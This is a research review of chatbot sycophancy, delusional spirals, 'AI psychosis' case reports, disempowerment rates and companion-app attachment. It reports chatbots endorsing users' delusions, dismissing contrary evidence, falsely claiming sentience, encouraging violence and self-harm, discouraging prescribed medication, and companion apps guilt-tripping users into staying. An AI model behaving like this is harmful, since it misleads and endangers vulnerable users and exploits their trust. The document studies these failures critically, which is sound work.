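The simulated user hears only from the chatbot and cannot end the conversation early, so the model leaves out the outside responses that helped Brooks give up his belief. It also omits loneliness, lost sleep and attachment, and its single fixed question can't grow into an elaborate story as the man's food receipt did.

The right value of π is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues cite tests by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 50% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. But those tests counted any change of answer towards the user's view as sycophancy. Models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

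Some real people could resist better than the model's unwarned user, who calculates perfectly but is certain that the chatbot is impartial. Many people start out more suspicious than that, so PPC Land overstates her case when it describes the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. The model does show that careful reasoning gives little protection to someone who is wrong about how their source selects its evidence. This counts against the idea that only foolish or ill people can be misled in this way.

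### A test with human participants

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested whether selected examples have this effect on people. They began with a mathematical model in which many users each pick a hypothesis in proportion to how likely it seems, tell a chatbot, and receive an example generated as if that hypothesis were true. If the users all treat their examples as independent evidence and update by Bayes' rule, the average probability they give each hypothesis doesn't change, so the group learns nothing. But an individual who keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis becomes steadily surer of it.

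The researchers recruited 557 people online for a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 their current guess and how likely they thought it was to be right, and the chatbot gave them more sequences. The sequences 8, 10, 12 and 2, 8, 14 both follow the true rule, but to someone who guessed "increases by 2", the first looks like confirmation and the second shows that the guess is wrong.

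When the chatbot had no special instructions about which sequences to choose, participants became 5.4 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although only 5.9% found the rule. Results were similar when it was told to confirm their guesses, with confidence rising by 9.5 points and 8.4% finding the rule. Among participants who saw random sequences of even numbers, confidence fell by 56.8 points and 29.5% found the rule.

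The ordinary chatbot did not need to flatter participants to have this effect. When a chatbot was told to validate participants enthusiastically, but not told how to choose sequences, 11.8% of them ended up with the right answer. That is about twice the ordinary chatbot's figure, though the difference could be chance. This suggests that removing praise from a chatbot's replies might leave much of the problem in place.

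The comparison with random sequences was not one of the hypotheses that Batista and Griffiths registered in advance. More people in the random-sequence group also left without giving a final confidence rating, 16.1% compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses were confirmed, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of more than 60 points. A five-minute number puzzle is also very different from a delusion. Participants had no stake in their guesses, and the researchers say the effect could be weaker or stronger for beliefs that people care about.

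### Chat logs from 19 people

In a Stanford-led study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users, and others came from a public survey and journalists' contacts. Where the logs identified the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. The shortest log had 125 messages and the longest had 121,415, nearly a third of the total.

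Several participants believed they had made scientific discoveries, and one decided to tell space agencies about a way to see into the future. Another participant began by writing a screenplay with ChatGPT and fell in love with one of the characters. Another showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had uncovered a secret.

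#### How the team coded the messages

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each for something a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient or an expression of suicidal thoughts. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. They counted a code as present if the score was at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

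Members of the team checked 560 of these judgments without seeing Gemini's answers. Gemini's answers matched the majority of three raters 77.9% of the time, but it applied codes too often. When it marked a code as present, the raters agreed in only 61% of cases. Its reliability varied considerably between codes, so some findings are much better supported than others.

#### Sycophancy

The introduction to the study's first version, from March 2026, put sycophancy at more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, but a figure caption put it at more than 70%. The team's project page, which cites the version published in the proceedings of the 2026 FAccT conference, also gives more than 70%, so that is the figure to use.

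The 70% category includes encouragement, found in 65% of messages on average, and summaries of what the user had just written, found in 36.3%. Good listeners also do these things, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots endorsed false beliefs. Two more worrying behaviors were less common. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in about 29% of their messages and dismissed contrary evidence in 2.7%. They attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%, but that figure is unreliable, since the raters confirmed only 4 of the 13 cases that Gemini flagged in the check.

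The study also had no comparison group, so the share of messages that count as sycophantic might also be 70% in long, harmless conversations with GPT-4o. The participants had volunteered because they felt harmed, and the team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Such a sample can show which behaviours occur in severe cases, and their order and form, but not how many users are affected, whether the behaviours are more common in harmful conversations than in others, or whether they caused the harm. The founder of the Human Line Project told Futurism that the findings match the 350 cases submitted to the group, but people also submit those cases because something went wrong.

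#### Claims of sentience and romance

The findings on sentience are firmer. Chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages on average, and did so in 18 of the 19 logs. In the check, the raters confirmed 13 of the 14 such cases Gemini flagged. Every user treated the chatbot as a person at some point.

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a message expressing such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This is partly because romantic messages come in clusters, as they would in any romantic role-play.

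Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot as after other messages at the same relative point. Romance may have kept people talking, or people may have become romantic in conversations they already found most absorbing. Moore and colleagues still recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or platonic attachment or misrepresent their sentience. Such a rule would also affect people who enjoy these conversations without harm, and a study of 19 harmed users can't show how much they would lose.

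#### Responses to crisis

Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Most came from a few participants, one of whom died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

| The chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
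| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The rates in the bottom row are alarming but uncertain. The researchers confirmed the users' messages by hand, but relied on Gemini to classify the chatbots' responses. When raters checked ten responses that Gemini had classified as facilitating violence, they agreed with only three. They also agreed with only three of ten for self-harm. The true rates could therefore be considerably lower. Some cases are clear, though. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

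Jared Moore, the study's lead author, called these conversations "edge cases" within the group, according to Futurism.

#### Who led whom?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to estimate how user and chatbot influenced each other. In its statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will too, and this influence fades with every turn. The team estimated how strong the influence was and how long it lasted along four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages.

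A model with all four paths fitted the logs much better than one without any influence from chatbot to user. This supports the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next message, but that effect fell by half in less than one turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted somewhat longer.

The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that the next message would endorse a delusion, whereas the user's earlier messages raised those odds by about a quarter. This makes sense because a chat model continues a text that includes its own earlier messages. Chandra's simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so its earlier messages don't directly influence its later ones.

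These estimates show which messages tend to precede which, but something outside the logs could have affected both the user's messages and the chatbot's. For example, a user who was sleeping less each night might write stranger messages and draw stranger replies. Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to test this experimentally by deliberately drawing people into long delusional conversations.

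If the chatbot's own past messages do sustain a delusion, starting a new conversation should help, because it removes them. But a memory feature can bring some of them back, and so can the user. One participant had the chatbot write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing both whether a model avoids endorsing a delusion and whether it can recover once it has endorsed one. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real logs to build such a test.

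## How many users are affected, and does the chatbot cause the harm?

The logs of 19 harmed users can't show how common such harm is, but OpenAI and Anthropic can search conversations from across their user bases, and both have published estimates. They counted warning signs in text, so their estimates don't show whether the chatbot caused the harm. Psychiatrists have studied that question through case reports, hospital records and surveys.

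### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of warning sign are. The company's chief executive had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the estimates can be converted into numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
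| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because some users show more than one kind of sign. In the suicide row, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

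OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asking outside experts to review its definitions, and using a detection system to find matching conversations in real traffic. Because the system works only from text, it might flag a novelist drafting a paranoid character, and it would miss a severely ill man who asks only for recipes. The estimates also count signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it, so the 0.07% includes people with bipolar disorder who become manic for other reasons and show signs of it in their messages that week.

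OpenAI calls these its "current best estimates" and warns that they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. Later figures may not be comparable, so a lower one could reflect a narrower definition rather than an improvement in safety. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, as warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

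### Why rare conditions are hard to count

OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users:

- 700 show the signs, and the detector flags 630 of them.
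- 999,300 do not, and the detector wrongly flags about 999 of them.

The detector flags 1,629 people, and 630 of those flags (39%) are correct. Counting every flag as a case would give a rate of 0.16%, more than double the true rate.

A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct the count:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

Estimates of how many users are affected depend heavily on the detector's false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 0.07% of users. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 healthy users, the true rate is 0.067%. If it wrongly flags five in 10,000, the true rate is 0.022%, a third as high. Clinicians can estimate the share of false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among millions of ordinary conversations. OpenAI's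 announcement explains this trade-off but gives no error rates for its own system.

False positives also limit what a company can do with a flag. If ChatGPT became more guarded with all 1,629 people flagged in the example, 61% of them would be treated this way by mistake.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's researchers looked for a broader kind of harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call a person disempowered when their beliefs become inaccurate, or when their judgments or actions no longer fit their own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases:

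- **Reality distortion**, in which Claude could leave the user with a false picture of the world, for example by confirming a government plot: 1 in 1,300 conversations.
- **Value judgment distortion**, in which the user hands moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is "toxic": 1 in 2,100.
- **Action distortion**, in which the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to that partner: 1 in 6,000.

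The team also recorded circumstances that might make harm more likely. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and about 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment to Claude. Distortion was more common when these circumstances were present.

Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software. In cases of reality distortion, Claude more often endorsed what the user already believed than invented facts, which it rarely did. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Users usually asked for this, with questions such as "am I wrong" or "what should I say", and they rarely pushed back on the answer.

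Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted or coached them on, and regretted it. One wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude.

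False alarms could instead make the figures too high. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard for counting severe cases, because a moderate conversation graded as severe still falls within one level. Moderate reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations. If Opus wrongly graded one moderate conversation as severe for every ten it graded correctly, those errors would make up more than half of the severe cases. The category for users who treat Claude as an authority over them also wrongly included many who had told Claude to call *them* "Master". The researchers advise against reading their rates as precise.

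Anthropic's rate of severe reality distortion, 0.076% of conversations, is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but this is probably a coincidence. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) call the two rates comparable in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, though they warn that the definitions are broad and the methods differ. OpenAI counted users in a week, while Anthropic counted conversations. If each user had ten conversations a week and the severe ones were spread evenly across users, about 0.76% of users would have at least one. Anthropic's category is also much wider than psychosis. It includes fabricated information, and a conversation in which Claude confirmed a worried user's self-diagnosis without caveats would count as severe.

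#### How users rated these conversations

The team studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. The rate was below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted against their own values or judgment, but still above average when it showed that the user had adopted a false belief.

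After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These ratings suggest that this would help with the regretted message to a former partner but much less with delusions, because people who still hold a false belief remain satisfied. The evidence is indirect, since each rating covers a whole conversation and people choose which conversations to rate.

The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase was spread over several months. The researchers could not separate the effect of new models from changes in who gave feedback or how freely people confided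 in Claude.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change the share of such answers. So this reward model did not favour disempowering answers the way users appeared to, but it did little to reduce them.

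### Four explanations for the clinical cases

When a patient arrives in hospital with delusions and a long chat history, there are at least four possible explanations:

- **Cause.** The chatbot was a catalyst, and the person would not otherwise have become delusional.
- **Worsening.** The chatbot amplified an existing illness or made it harder to treat.
- **Attraction.** People who are becoming ill turn to chatbots, perhaps because they are awake at night, isolated or preoccupied with an idea.
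- **Content.** The person would have been just as ill without chatbots, and the delusion happens to be about AI.

Different explanations may be right for different patients, and more than one can hold for the same patient. Which explanations are common matters to developers because a less sycophantic model could prevent harm where the chatbot causes or worsens an illness, but would change little where the patient merely uses a chatbot while ill or has delusions about one.

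### New delusions in people without earlier psychosis

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she was not crazy. Her delusions resolved in hospital on antipsychotic medication. They returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots intensively.

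UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* presents the case as evidence that people without any such history can become delusional during immersive chatbot use. The case can't show that the chatbot was responsible, because the woman had several other risk factors and her relapse followed two other changes that could each have caused it. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in her care, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

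In other cases, drug use makes it harder to tell whether the chatbot caused the psychosis. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, report a patient who had AI-associated and substance-induced psychosis together. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a party, then slept about five hours over six nights. His doctors had the transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT and still judged the drugs to be the more likely cause.

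The case report does give fairly direct evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment, whatever started the illness. In the transcript, ChatGPT gave the man some sensible advice, including to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked about mania, it told him, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed in the emergency department, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug.

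Hospital records suggest that catalyst cases are uncommon. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. The raters classed three of these as catalyst cases and 18 as amplification.

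The 28 patients make up 0.013% of the total, which Bergson and colleagues write "converges with" OpenAI's estimates. The comparison is weak because the 0.013% covers psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates cover all ChatGPT users in a single week. The 0.013% also depends on a clinician having asked about chatbots and written down the answer.

Only one of the population studies compares people who use AI with people who don't. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, using a standard screening questionnaire on unusual experiences, such as suspicion or hearing things, and how distressing they were. The 846 who had used generative AI scored 13.9 on average and the 106 who never had scored 13.1, a difference that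 could easily be due to chance. If just trying a chatbot often caused such experiences, the gap should have been larger. However, the survey had too few non-users to detect a modest effect or a rare one.

### Worsening or attraction?

The same survey found a clear link between elevated risk and heavy AI use. Buck and Maheux treated a score of 20 or more as elevated risk, which is a reason for further assessment, not a diagnosis. Among AI users at elevated risk, 22% used it several times a day, compared with 10% of those at low risk. They were also more likely to regard it as a therapist (46% compared with 22%).

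These results could mean that distressed people seek out chatbots, that heavy use worsens distress, or that loneliness causes both distress and heavy use. Buck and Maheux note that earlier research linked psychosis risk to intensive internet use in general, which gives the first explanation some independent support.

Clinical cases show that people with mental illness can be drawn to chatbots and get worse at the same time. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. His doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The psychosis came before the heavy use, so the chatbot did not cause it. We can't tell from the sequence alone whether the conversations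 held back his recovery or whether he talked to the chatbot more because he was still ill.

The Vanderbilt study had two comparison groups, which most of this research lacks. One consisted of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who used chatbots harmlessly, for instance to find recipes. Of the 28 patients with harmful use, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of those with harmless use. Bergson and colleagues infer that people early in a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. That is plausible, but people may also turn to chatbots to explain strange experiences that are new to them. Clinicians may also ask more questions about a first episode than about later ones.

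These records also can't easily prove that chatbot use worsened psychosis. Raters put a patient in the harmful group because the clinicians' notes described chatbot use that worsened the psychosis. The study can describe such patients, but it relied on the clinicians' judgment about the worsening and did not test it.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. The search found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, most often by worsening delusions. Records of such cases became more common over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff, and suspects that many cases went unrecorded. Other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The researchers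 say the study does not establish that chatbot use caused the harm.

### Delusions that are merely about AI

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for over a century. Some delusions about AI would therefore be expected even if chatbots were harmless. The other comparison group at Vanderbilt consisted of 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but whose notes recorded no chatbot use. The same number of patients had harmful use, so counting every delusion about AI as "AI psychosis" would have doubled the total.

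Survey answers raise the same problem. In Buck and Maheux's sample, 17% of the elevated-risk group agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them, compared with 3% of the low-risk group. Someone who already suspects their neighbours might agree because a chatbot reinforced the suspicion, or because they read the suspicion into whatever it wrote.

But content alone can't explain the transcripts. The doctors of the man who had taken mushrooms could read the chatbot's remarks about his awakening, so he wasn't imagining them.

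The clinical evidence best supports the claim that chatbots sometimes worsen an illness that has already begun. The evidence that they are the main cause of new illness is weaker. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, says that the existing reports cannot establish either claim. That is a fair reading if establishing a claim means ruling out other explanations, which no study has done.

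### What would separate the explanations

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that there are hardly any estimates of how many people in clinical care use chatbots for their mental health. Without better estimates, the 38 harmed patients in Denmark could be a large or tiny share of the patients who use chatbots. Clinics could ask every new patient about chatbot use, then compare those who got worse with patients of the same age, diagnosis and stage of illness who used chatbots just as much but did not get worse.

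To distinguish attraction from the other explanations, researchers need to know whether symptoms or chatbot use increased first. They could recruit young people at elevated risk before they become ill and record both every few weeks. Chat logs, used with patients' consent, would also help because they show when a strange idea first appeared and whether the user or the chatbot introduced it. But a person's sleep or mood may deteriorate before anything shows in the log.

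A randomised trial could test more directly whether chatbots make patients' symptoms worse. Doctors could give all patients the usual treatment and help half of them, chosen at random, to stop using chatbots. The man who had taken mushrooms stopped using ChatGPT in hospital, but he also stopped taking drugs, slept and received medication, so nobody can tell how much stopping ChatGPT helped.

Developers already run A/B tests, and the most informative comparison would be one that randomly assigns users to a standard version of a model or a less sycophantic one, then compares how often signs of psychosis or mania appear in each group. People who were already becoming ill would be about equally common in both groups, so attraction and content could not explain a difference between them. False alarms would also affect both groups, though they would make a real difference harder to detect.

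Such a test would have to be very large. Suppose the less sycophantic version reduced the true rate by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.056%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction at the usual 5% significance level, a developer with a perfect detector would need about 500,000 users in each group. With the detector in the earlier example, it would need about 1.5 million in each. That is more people than any hospital could recruit, but fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users.

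## What does chatbot use do to attachment, loneliness and relations with other people?

Loneliness and attachment are far more common than psychosis, so researchers can study them in randomised trials with hundreds or a few thousand people. These trials show that a chatbot's manner can change how attached people become to it within a month, but they have mostly not found an increase in loneliness over that time.

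### Two four-week trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run by MIT and OpenAI. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

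Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, and lonelier people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the chatbot's manner more directly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly Llama-3.1-70B sought a relationship with its user, using a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a trait in a model's internal activity. Adding the vector to that activity made the model joke, show emotion, talk about itself and express interest in the user, while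 subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could set the vector's strength anywhere from −1 to +1.

They assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one of five strengths. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about British politics. The table compares users of a relationship-seeking model with users of a relationship-avoiding one, on scales from 0 to 100.

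| Participants' rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | +10.3 |
| The AI is engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI between conversations | +2.7 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

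Participants' pleasure in talking to the models faded faster than their attachment to them. They found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting increased over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a divergence between "wanting" and "liking", which psychologists also study in addiction.

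The relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. A change of that size would move an average person past about 2% of the population. The models had no significant effect on loneliness and social connection either. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. A comparison with a separate group who had used the AI only once suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect, but the researchers did not assign people to that group at random.

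An average could hide a few people who became dependent. Kirk and colleagues looked for participants whose sadness at parting from the model rose while their liking for it fell, and 23% fitted this pattern. They estimate that one extra person shows the pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. The first estimate implies that about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking model showed the pattern, compared with 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding one. Most of that 25% would probably have shown it however the model behaved, and some cases may reflect ordinary fluctuation in people's ratings. The pattern is an early sign of possible dependence, well short of a clinical problem.

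Participants became most attached at a moderate relationship-seeking strength of +0.5, and they liked the most effusive version less. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about +0.3, fairly close to the strength at which attachment peaked. People overrate such models at first, so a developer who trains on ratings of single conversations will tend to make a model more relationship-seeking than its users would want after a month.

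### Can a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. The companion helped largely because people felt heard, and it kept helping when they talked to it every day for a week. People also underestimated how much it would help.

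*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a longer trial, in which University of British Columbia researchers recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many are lonely. For two weeks, each student either texted a first-year student they didn't know, messaged a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

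Sam did improve students' mood more than the journal did, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students showed empathy in return more often to a person, and Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, warns that students have many chances to meet people and that chatbot companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly people.

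In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant effect on social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. Ordinary people given a companion for a few weeks do not usually find it hard to stop. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In the Canadian trial, students were more likely to keep texting their human partner after the study than to keep talking to Sam.

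The experiments that found relief and the trials that found none may both be right, because a person can feel less lonely after a conversation and still have as few friends as before. The Canadian study used a standard questionnaire about feeling left out or lacking companionship, and people's answers depend on much more than what happened in the last half hour.

#### A year of use

No trial has lasted a year, but two studies have followed people for that long. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and later used them more for companionship and confided in them more. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person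 and had lower wellbeing.

These links were small. Users who were one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people than average. Those who spent one standard deviation more time with people than average were about 0.14 standard deviations higher in wellbeing. Multiplying the two figures suggests that a one standard deviation increase in intensity of use goes with a drop in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations through less time with people. Zhang and colleagues controlled for wellbeing at the start, but they measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the chatbot use may not have come first. For example, a user whose best friend had moved away might have seen fewer people, felt worse and then turned to a chatbot.

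The other study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used chatbots socially more often, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The researchers think loneliness and social chatbot use may each increase the other, but they urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

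#### How relief and dependence can go together

Suppose a man feels lonely every evening and a chatbot reliably makes him feel better for an hour. Because the relief doesn't last, he has a good reason to return each evening. If the chatbot replaces calls to a friend, he may gradually become lonelier and need it more, but if it replaces television, he may lose nothing. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Yutong Zhang calls this kind of companionship a "social snack" because it satisfies people briefly without giving them what they need in the long run.

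Some users are less lonely and more dependent at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a review, describes research that sorted companion users into types, one of which, the "satisfied dependents", reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. A developer who measured only loneliness or only dependence would miss either the benefit or the harm to these people.

Comfort from a chatbot reminds other users of the human support they lack. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use companion chatbots, felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to.

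### When the user says goodbye

Companies earn money from companion apps through subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues studied what the apps do when a user tries to leave. In three datasets, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers tested six popular apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people judged whether the reply tried to manipulate the user into staying.

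| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were to make the user feel guilty, hint at something the user would miss, or describe the character physically holding the user back. The goodbyes came from a simulated user, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". Real users might receive different replies after months with the same companion.

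To test whether such replies work, the researchers built a companion chatbot and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each person then sent a farewell, received one of six replies, and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. People who received a plain goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds, and the other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. The paper's claim that engagement rose "up to 14×" fits the number of messages people sent, but the time they stayed rose only about sixfold.

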